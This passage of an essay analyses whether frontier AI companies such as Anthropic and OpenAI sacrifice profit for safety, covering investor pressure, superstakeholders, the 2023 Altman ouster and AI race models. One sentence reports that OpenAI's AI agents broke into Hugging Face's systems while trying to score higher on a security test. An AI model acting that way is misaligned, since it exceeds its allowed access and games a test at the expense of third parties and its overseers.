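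The fourth premise is harder to dismiss. If one company's leaders decide how fast the world should get more powerful AI, they are making a public decision that nobody elected them to make, even if they mean well. Amodei's answer is partly to ask for laws, including ones that would require risk assessments and make companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. Friedman could hardly object to a company obeying such laws. Until they exist, though, each company has to choose a speed, and choosing the most profitable one also affects everyone else.

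### Harms that money cannot undo

Friedman's division of labour works if the owners can use the profit to put right whatever the company did wrong. The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that they often can't. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass shootings. A shareholder worried about shootings could spend the dividends on gun control, but Walmart would probably do more good by not selling the magazines.

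Hart and Zingales put this into a simple model. A company can choose a clean method or a dirty one that earns more and harms outsiders:

| Method | Profit | Damage to others | Profit minus damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Dirty | $150 | $60 | $90 |

Each owner gives other people's losses a weight λ, between 0 (indifference) and 1 (the same concern as for their own money). To someone with weight λ, the dirty method is worth 150 − 60λ. The clean method is worth 100, so the owner prefers it if:

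100 > 150 − 60λ, or λ > 50/60 ≈ 0.83

The number λ is a way to measure the philanthropic motive. An owner with a λ of 0.5 cares about strangers quite a lot but would still choose the dirty method.

Friedman would advise the owners to earn the $150 and spend some of it on repairs. If they can undo the whole $60 of damage for $20, they keep $130 and nobody is worse off, which beats the clean method. If repairs cost more than $50 or are impossible, the clean method is better. Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about ordinary corporate donations, since shareholders can usually donate just as well as a company can. They disagree with him about how many harms are cheap to undo afterwards, and the cost varies from one harm to another.

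Some harms from AI are cheaper to remedy than others. If AI puts people out of work, governments or the companies' owners can replace at least the lost income, although not the status or companionship that a job provides. If poorer people cannot afford the best models, someone can pay for their access later. The AI founders' promises to give away most of their wealth could help a good deal with such harms.

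Other harms, like those from the magazines, are hard or impossible to undo. Once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are published or stolen, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. Donations cannot bring back people killed in an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, and if people lose control of an AI system, they may have no chance to repair the damage. Most of these harms are uncertain, but they are easiest to prevent before the company trains or releases the model, which is also when prevention conflicts most directly with speed. In these cases Hart and Zingales have the better argument, and a company cannot make up for rushing by giving money away later.

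Hart and Zingales also warn that, under their own position, managers can use ethical concerns as an excuse to please themselves, because such concerns are hard to quantify. They prefer to guard against this by letting shareholders vote on company policy. At Anthropic, by contrast, the co-founders can outvote the other shareholders on general matters.

### Judging particular acts

A company's act is good evidence of a philanthropic motive if it meets three conditions. The company expected to lose money by it, or time and a lead that it valued. The company could have done otherwise without breaking the law or suffering something worse. And it had no good reason to expect that customers, recruits or a higher share price would make up for the loss.

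Managers' expectations matter more than the outcome, because a real sacrifice can turn out to be profitable by luck. An act that meets all three conditions might still come from ambition or from a belief that the company must win. Failing to meet them is only weak evidence against a philanthropic motive, since generous people do profitable things as well.

Companies also publicise the sacrifices they make and leave out those they decline. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that looked like an attempt to win the race, among them computing deals worth $500 billion and quiet changes to its safety commitments. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, Calvin added that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's employees would have taken them as proof of greed.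 Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made. The most striking was its delay in releasing a model at its new "Mythos" level. Anthropic had the model by February 2026, but until its safeguards were ready in June, only a few partners had access, and they used it to strengthen their defences against hackers.

Four months is a long time in this industry, and patching a computer system before a break-in is much better than paying compensation afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with some acts of this kind, done at substantial cost, and finds other acts deeply disappointing. That seems fair. Calvin's thought experiment is also worth using, because the cases below are easier to judge with the companies' names swapped.

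On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to alignment and related projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Five months earlier, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had doubted that Anthropic's calls for a slowdown were genuine. The delay is better evidence that they were genuine than another essay would have been.

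The benefit to the public may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the progress still happens because research continues during the six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects a larger effect from Anthropic's separate promise to wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making models more capable. Doing this throughout a period of very fast progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

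Those figures measure the benefit to the world, but the test depends on how much the company loses. If the next model would have raised Anthropic's sales by 10%, six weeks without it would cost the company roughly $800 million at the third quarter's rate of sales. The true cost could be much lower if, as another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered, Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Only the company's plans from before the decision could show whether this was the case.

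Amodei says no security or safety incident led to the delay, so by his account it was avoidable. It is less clear whether Anthropic benefited from it. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, a paper gain of roughly $130 billion, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. That rise makes it difficult to call the delay a large sacrifice, though one morning's prices don't show that investors were rewarding caution or that Amodei expected them to.

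Early in 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise in writing not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. 虎嗅 puts the lost contract at $200 million, when Anthropic's sales were running at about $9 billion a year. Anthropic could bear to lose around 2% of its annual sales. The label was a far bigger threat because it could stop other defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. The Pentagon applied the label in March, and Anthropic sued.

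Anthropic could have avoided all this by accepting the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI, which said it had kept similar limits, reached its own agreement within a day. Anthropic did benefit from refusing, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps and the refusal probably pleased its staff. But provoking the government for the sake of downloads would have been reckless. Of the acts discussed here, this is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle. Even if the sacrifice was sincere, Friedman might have objected that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the army uses its tools.

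OpenAI's older tax filings described its mission as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the newer version, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, treats the loss of "safely" as part of a pattern. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI's charter had used nearly the same short wording since 2018, and the filing now matches it. The edit neither cost nor saved OpenAI any money, so the test cannot settle the matter. If the wording matters, the removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" deserves at least as much attention as the removal of "safely", because by then OpenAI plainly did need to generate a financial return.

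The same review lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years, including the one that prepared for severe risks. Dissolving them is stronger evidence than a missing word, though some of the work may have moved to other teams.

OpenAI has also accepted delays for safety reasons. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a security test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause was costly, but OpenAI could hardly have avoided it. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because its safety work was unfinished. That decision might be a real sacrifice, but it might also have been a sensible time to wait, since the company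 was soon struggling to raise money at the price it wanted.

In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract under which its AI analysed drone footage, and it then pledged not to build AI for weapons. The contract was tiny by Google's standards, so the company gave up little revenue, and the decision was not entirely voluntary, because thousands of employees had signed a protest letter. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague said that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They may have sincerely changed their minds, but keeping the pledge would also have cost Google more than before, because armies now wanted to buy much more AI.

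xAI offers a plainer case. Around New Year 2026, Grok made an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, many of them of real people. With regulators in several countries demanding action, the company first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers. That was not a free choice, and it may have sold some subscriptions.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Public acts can be interpreted in more than one way, so private messages written before anyone expected a lawsuit are valuable evidence of motive. Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, made many of these messages public. In May 2015, Altman sent Musk a short email that touched on public benefit, rivalry and money. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit, so that the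 technology would belong to the world, but with start-up-style pay for the staff if it worked.

They appear again in 2017, when the founders argued over whether to add a for-profit company and who would run it. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote there that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, worried in an email that Musk could end up with absolute control over AGI, and he asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Brockman's question shows that helping humanity was not the only motive, but people who cared only about money would not have spent so long on who should control a machine that did not exist.

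A person can profit from a company's decisions without owning shares in it. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from the lawsuit that he holds more than $2 billion of stakes in about nine companies that do business with it. One of them, the chipmaker Cerebras, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These stakes make his lack of OpenAI shares much weaker evidence that he is disinterested, though they don't prove that his investments influenced the deals.

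Even a pure motive at a company's founding would be a poor guide to its later conduct, because a new company has so little to give up. OpenAI had no customers or share price to protect in 2015. In Hart and Zingales's example, an owner with λ = 0.9 chooses the clean method, since 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.83. If the business grows and the dirty method earns $157 instead of $150, the threshold rises to 57/60, or 0.95. The same owner, with the same values, then chooses the dirty method, although society would still be better off with the clean one.

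Values can change too, especially when people can justify each compromise by their belief that the company must win. New employees and investors join for their own reasons, and market pressure can wear away a company's commitments, a process Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". They also point out that every founder eventually loses control. Their example is the Ford Foundation, whose later leaders went against its founder's wishes even though it had no shareholders to satisfy. They consider this an exception among charitable foundations, and expect companies to find it harder than foundations do to keep like-minded people in charge.

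## How dependence on investors, suppliers and staff shapes a company

Market pressure reaches a company through people who have something it needs. A frontier AI firm needs money, computing power and researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) distinguishes formal control of a start-up, such as board seats and vetoes, from the informal control of anyone who can withhold these resources. Weiss argues that even directors who cared only about the public might give in to their demands if the company would otherwise fail.

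### Money in instalments

Investors in young companies usually pay in stages so that they can stop if things go badly. Suppose a laboratory needs $3 billion to build a model and raises $1 billion at a time. When it asks for the third billion, it has spent two and has nothing to sell. The investors can then ask for an earlier release or a smaller safety team, and refusing could waste the laboratory's work so far. They may not even have to ask, because managers who will need more money can guess what investors want. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite Weiss's view that venture investors may use this leverage to make a firm give safety a lower priority.

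The investors also depend on the laboratory, since they lose their first $2 billion if it fails. Their threat to leave is most convincing when they have invested little or when the laboratory has nobody else to ask for money.

OpenAI's investors made funding depend on its restructuring. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, press reports said that investors could ask for their money back unless it became a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion at risk was about one and a half times OpenAI's revenue for 2025.

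OpenAI finished restructuring that October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December. The investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Since SoftBank still paid, the investors apparently cared a great deal about removing the cap but were willing to accept the nonprofit's control, at least once public officials had intervened.

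Investors may not accept OpenAI's structure indefinitely. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if its structure kept it from getting a reasonable price when it sells shares to the public.

### Suppliers that own shares

Some of the largest investors in AI firms also sell them chips or computing time. Much of Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of credits for Microsoft's cloud, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

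Several of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its public offering in November. Five of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. After the two sales, Google owned 13.4% of the company, and Amazon, which did not take part, owned 14.6%.

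A supplier that owns shares in its customer has different interests from an ordinary shareholder. Suppose it owns 14% of a laboratory and makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it sells. The laboratory's managers are considering buying another $1 billion of computing from it for a training run that will probably earn nothing. If the run does earn nothing, the supplier would bear $140 million of the loss as a shareholder but make $500 million as a seller. It would therefore favour the run even though the other shareholders would object.

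This kind of investor may care more about growth than about the laboratory's profit. Weiss adds that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to new technology or a bigger market for their own products. Limiting what they can earn from their shares does little to restrain them, because they benefit in these other ways.

Some contracts tie a supplier's investment directly to its products. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and began using AMD's chips. An arrangement like this rewards Anthropic for expanding on schedule, though it doesn't penalise safety research.

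Anthropic has limited its suppliers' formal power. All the shares in the private sale were non-voting Class N shares, which Amazon and Google also hold. The suppliers' other powers come from contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A company with several suppliers is also harder to pressure than one that depends entirely on a single supplier, as OpenAI did on Microsoft in 2023.

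### The share price and amoral drift

Selling shares to the public adds thousands of owners who have never met the managers. Many of these owners may prefer that the company do no harm. Hart and Zingales developed the idea of amoral drift to explain why such a company could still become steadily less ethical.

If people care about harm only when they feel responsible for it, someone might vote against selling a dangerous product but still be willing to own shares in a company that sells it, as long as other people made the decision. Such an investor would pay full price for the shares, so the company's bad behaviour would not lower its market value.

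A takeover shows how this works. In the earlier example, with the figures now per share, the clean method earns $100, and the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage. Shareholders who give that damage a weight (λ) of 0.9 value the dirty method at $150 − 0.9 × $60 = $96, so they all prefer the clean one.

A bidder who plans to use the dirty method now offers $150 a share, on condition that the owners of more than half the shares accept. Those who hold out will get the same price later if the bid succeeds, but they will lose $1 of interest by waiting. (These terms are an illustration, not part of Hart and Zingales's paper.)

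Suppose a shareholder owns one share among many thousands. The bid has about an even chance of succeeding whatever she does, so accepting early is worth an extra 50 cents to her on average. Her choice causes the harm only if it decides the outcome, in which case she swaps something she values at $100 for something she values at $96. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, her expected loss is $4 × 0.001, or less than half a cent, so she accepts. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the company turns dirty even though all its owners wanted it to stay clean.

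A shareholder vote would have the opposite result. A shareholder's vote earns her money only if it decides the outcome, so she might as well vote as if it will. This is one reason Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on company policy.

A bidder who wants to return the company to the clean method cannot easily do so, because he would have to pay $150 for shares that will earn only $100. Managers who want to keep their jobs may therefore adopt the dirty method themselves to avoid a hostile takeover. Hart and Zingales also think many directors choose the dirty method even when there is no bidder, because they believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

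The takeover part of the theory applies poorly to frontier AI companies. Nobody could win control of Anthropic by buying its public shares, since the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and a trust elects most of the board. OpenAI faced something like a hostile bid in February 2025, when a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of the company. OpenAI rejected the offer, which never went to a large number of small shareholders.

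A listed company's share price can also influence its managers. When the price falls, the company would raise less by selling new shares, and the shares it pays its staff are worth less. The company keeps the money it has already raised, because investors trade existing shares with each other.

Investors may also pay less for a company with an unusual purpose. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit could lead some investors to discount the shares. The data firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and thought the score could fall as low as 5.5 or rise only to 8.5 once the prospectus came out.

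Including the private sale, Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised nearly $120 billion. If doubts about Anthropic's mission had lowered the price by 5%, that would have cost them about $6 billion. This is a lot of money, but hardly enough to force a company in Anthropic's position to give it up.

### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* modifies Hart and Zingales's theory to account for "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in a company's future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had no scattered public shareholders when they designed their structures, yet both put most of their effort into protecting the board from shareholders. The article argues that they overlooked superstakeholders, who have more power. A company can carry on after an ordinary shareholder who disapproves of it sells, but it may not survive if most of its researchers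 leave or its cloud provider turns off the servers.

Start-ups pay people in shares because scarce researchers can demand more than the company has in cash. Shares also give employees a reason to favour risky plans. Employees on a fixed salary generally prefer a stable employer, since a risky plan could lose them their job and would earn them nothing extra if it worked. Those with shares gain if the plan works, and a good AI researcher can quickly find another job if it doesn't.

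OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. In February 2024 they sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price would have been worth about $2.8 million at the later one.

Staff can also press a company to do more for the public. Google's employees protested against its Pentagon contract, and a group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic. Employees' shares give them a reason to care about profit, but it may not outweigh every other reason they have for working there.

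Anthropic's employees will also have some formal power. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for staff other than the founders, with votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees together could overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

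OpenAI's nonprofit board provided a test of these ideas in November 2023. It had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On paper, few boards have been better protected from the profit motive, since none of OpenAI's investors had a seat and the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

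Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The board refused, and on Sunday night it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

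Investors wanted Altman back from the start, but OpenAI's board held out for two days. It gave way after the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Neither the staff nor Microsoft would have had as much influence alone. Cutting off OpenAI's servers would have damaged Microsoft's own investment, and the employees needed a new employer with enough computers to keep working together. This sequence of events fits the superstakeholder theory better than one in which shareholders have the most power.

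The employees' reasons for signing are less clear. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* emphasises their shares, though it describes its account as speculative. Altman's removal cast doubt on the sale to Thrive, which was already in preparation, and some investors considered valuing their stakes in OpenAI at zero. Many employees therefore stood to lose large sums within weeks.

However, the board's silence could also explain much of the revolt. The directors asked people to accept the sudden removal of a popular leader and would not say what he had done. Even Shear reportedly had trouble getting them to explain it in writing. Employees with no shares might have objected to that too. Some probably signed out of loyalty, or because they thought OpenAI would fall apart without Altman. Others may have signed because nearly everyone around them had, and because Altman might soon be their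 boss again.

Money alone doesn't explain Sutskever's conduct. He had a large stake in the company and still voted to dismiss Altman, then changed his mind when OpenAI seemed about to collapse. But it is hard to believe that several hundred employees acted only out of loyalty, unaffected by the threat to the share sale.

Employees' financial interests made them more likely to revolt, and the board's poor communication gave them a respectable reason to do so. No public evidence shows how much each of these motives mattered. If the board had explained itself on Friday, it might have kept more of the staff, though probably not all of them.

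People also disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Her account partly reconciles the two explanations, because directors who could not trust what Altman told them could not oversee safety.

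The directors still had the legal power to refuse on Tuesday. Sutskever later testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. She had a point in principle, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe should close rather than make it dangerous. But the employees would have continued the same work at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to humanity. Giving in may have been better for the mission by then, and a board that cares about its mission is vulnerable when staff threaten to take their work elsewhere.

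### Paying people differently

If shares turn employees into superstakeholders, a company could attach conditions to the shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees more shares after three years if the company has met its safety goals, and fewer if it has had accidents. However, whoever measured safety would have a lot of influence over everyone's pay. The targets might also be too easy. According to research the article cites, executives whose pay was tied to social or environmental targets nearly always met them, which suggests that those targets were easy. Three years may also be too short for the worst consequences of today's research to appear, but few recruits would agree to wait ten or twenty years for their money.

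A company could instead borrow enough to pay its staff and suppliers in cash. One proposal is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Another is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. In both cases, existing shareholders would lose money by pushing the company away from its mission.

These ideas depend on lenders who will accept a poor return for the sake of the mission, and according to the article there are probably too few of them. OpenAI's experience with donations supports this. Such bonds might still pay for some of a firm's work, such as safety research, even if they could never cover its computing bills.

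### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Altman's return is one of the main examples in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. The post argues that the leading AI companies must act as profit-maximisers whatever their founders want. Its reasoning comes down to four steps:

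1. A company needs enormous sums to stay at the frontier.
2. The people who have such sums invest them where they expect the best return.
3. Spending on a mission lowers the return.
4. Firms that spend on their mission therefore raise less, fall behind and lose their place to firms that don't.

The post concludes that the public should expect little from unusual corporate structures or voluntary safety policies. It recommends having governments make the rules and treating AI companies' policy work like any other industry's lobbying.

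The figures in the earlier sections make the first step in the argument hard to deny. DeepSeek managed without outside investors until June 2026, but only because its founder owned a hedge fund.

Suppliers that invest in AI companies do so partly to sell more chips and computing time, so they don't simply look for the best return on their shares. This doesn't mean they support a company's mission, but the company can sometimes get their money by being a good customer rather than by maximising its own profit.

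Founders can also set their own terms when investors are very eager to back them. Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and started Thinking Machines Lab, where she negotiated the power to outvote the rest of the board. An investor with 25 years' experience told Fortune (2025) that this was "a moment of extreme leverage", though he added that not every founder could ask for such a deal. Her voting power did not stop two of her co-founders from leaving for OpenAI in January 2026.

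Founders with leverage over investors may not use it for the public's benefit. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a memo by the law firm Goodwin, describes AI founders winning terms that investors would refuse in a less competitive market. Several of these terms let founders sell their own shares early and pay less tax on the gain.

Some investors knowingly accept a company's mission. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its listing was still the largest ever. One reader of the forum post similarly noted that OpenAI had attracted billions from Microsoft while it still limited investors' returns. OpenAI later found that it could not raise the larger sums it wanted on those terms. Investors may accept a mission that costs them little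 but become stricter as the amounts grow.

A mission can also raise the return, contrary to the third step. It may attract staff as well as the careful customers discussed earlier. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic kept about 80% of its employees for two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, so its mission may not fully explain the difference. Weiss warns that a company that limits what employees can earn may lose the best of them. A mission probably helps with recruitment only if the pay is competitive.

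The fourth step depends on how far behind a firm would fall. Suppose the computing power used to train the best models quadruples every year, which is close to the pace of recent years. A firm that spends a share *s* of its budget on its mission has that much less for computing, and reaches any given scale later than an otherwise identical rival by:

365 × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln 4 days

The delay is about two weeks if *s* is 5% and about two months if it is 20%. Most customers would not notice a two-week delay, but a two-month delay could cost the firm some sales without necessarily ruining it. The gap will grow if the leader's extra sales pay for a larger model next time, which the formula leaves out. The formula also omits the cost of withholding a finished model, which could be far more than 5% of a budget.

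The argument is therefore better evidence that a company's generosity is limited than that it is impossible. A frontier AI company has to offer investors and staff terms close to those its rivals offer, and the more it needs their money or work at the time, the closer those terms have to be.

Anthropic needs investors less than it did a year ago. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, which alone would cover the roughly $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year to September 2027 and leave about $46 billion. However, it has to honour its computing contracts even if it decides to slow down. For the next year or so, contracts with suppliers will probably restrict Anthropic more than its shareholders can.

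## Whether competition leaves room to put the public first

Even a company with plenty of money and patient investors may lose sales, without making anyone safer, if it slows down and its rivals don't. In a commentary on Amodei's September 2026 essay, Stephen Downes relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. That argument may be right, depending on how many rivals there are, how close behind they are and how much they care about avoiding a disaster, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going.

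### A race with numbers

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of firms racing to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it. Each player, or firm, has three numbers:

- Capability is how fast the firm could develop the AI if it took no precautions.
- Safety is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the firm's AI causes no disaster if that firm wins. Precautions slow the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
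- Enmity, also from 0 to 1, is how bad the firm thinks it would be for a rival to win safely. At 0 the firm doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

A firm's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. If there is a disaster, everyone's payoff is 0.

Suppose there are two firms, which know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is worth almost *s* − 0.2 to the follower, and staying behind is worth 0.5*s*. The follower therefore stays behind only if:

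0.5*s* ≥ *s* − 0.2, or *s* ≤ 0.2/0.5 = 0.4

The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the highest at which it still wins, so the chance of disaster is 60%. It would like to be safer, since a disaster would also deprive it of the prize, but at any higher level it would lose the race. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose one firm starts to care about outsiders, and minds the harm a disaster would do them as much as losing the whole prize. Compared with winning, a disaster becomes twice as bad for this firm as before, but a rival's victory is no worse. Its enmity therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

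Bova and colleagues give every firm the same enmity, but the reasoning also works when enmities differ. If only the follower's enmity falls, the leader can raise its safety to 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 before the follower would want to overtake, and the risk falls to 20%. If only the leader's enmity falls and it still tries to win, the risk stays at 60%, because the follower is as ready to overtake as before.

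A well-meaning leader could instead insist on full safety and accept defeat. The follower would then win with a safety level just under 0.8, because it needs to be only slightly faster, and the risk would again be about 20%. But if the leader went back to racing once it saw the follower's choice, the follower would cut its safety again, and they would end up back at 0.4.

A third firm makes this kind of sacrifice dangerous. Suppose it is 0.05 behind the follower and also has an enmity of 0.5. If the leader drops back, the other two race with only 0.05 between them, and the winner's safety is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

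| Case | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two firms, both with enmity 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The follower cares about outsiders | 0.8 | 20% |
| The leader cares about outsiders but still races to win | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader insists on full safety and loses | Just under 0.8 | About 20% |
| The same, with a third firm close behind the follower | 0.1 | 90% |

Several frontier AI companies are closely matched, so the last row is probably the closest to reality, and it supports Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. But the same model also counts against founding another frontier company. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and every firm has an enmity of 0.5, the average risk is about 73% with two firms and 87% with five, because more firms usually means a smaller gap between the top two.

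The percentages are only illustrations, and the model assumes a single finishing line. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that AI companies may instead be in a race that never ends, and that coming first may not be worth much. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The less a firm gains by being first, the less reason it has to cut corners.

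### When customers reward safety

Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the supplier can pay for extra training that makes such mistakes rarer.

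Tsoy finds that the competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can serve more customers, including some from its rivals. The agency gains from all of this extra business, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from bookings that move from one agency to another.

The effect can be large. If four agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas put their safety investment about 41% above the level that would maximise industry profit. Even so, it would be about 6% below the best level for the businesses and their customers together.

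The supplier may spend too little on safety because it has to pay for the work before it negotiates its fees. Suppose $60 million of extra training would save the agencies $100 million. If the supplier can bargain for only half of that saving, it would receive $50 million and lose $10 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off if they all paid the supplier more, but they negotiate separately, so it doesn't get the extra money.

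OpenAI and Anthropic are suppliers of this kind, so they have the weaker incentive. However, Tsoy's main model has only one supplier. If there were several, a business that wanted to avoid accidents could switch to a supplier with safer AI, which would give each supplier another reason to invest in safety.

The model leaves out catastrophic risks. Its companies seek only profit and have no mission, and none needs investors to stay in business. Its measure of welfare also doesn't directly include harm to customers from accidents. The model is therefore good evidence that markets can reduce everyday errors, but it gives little reason to expect them to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic.

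Askell and colleagues explain why the two kinds of risk differ. Customers reward safety only if they can judge it, and few people can inspect a complicated AI system. Customers also have less reason to pay for the safety of outsiders. If Tsoy's travel chatbot fails, the business that chose it suffers most of the harm, but if a model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims have no contract with anyone involved.

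### Backing the more careful company

Someone who wants safer AI might give the most careful company more money or cheaper chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, tested this idea with a model in which firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of all firms' combined performance. The equations were too complicated to solve by hand, so they used a computer to find the firms' best strategies under many combinations of assumptions.

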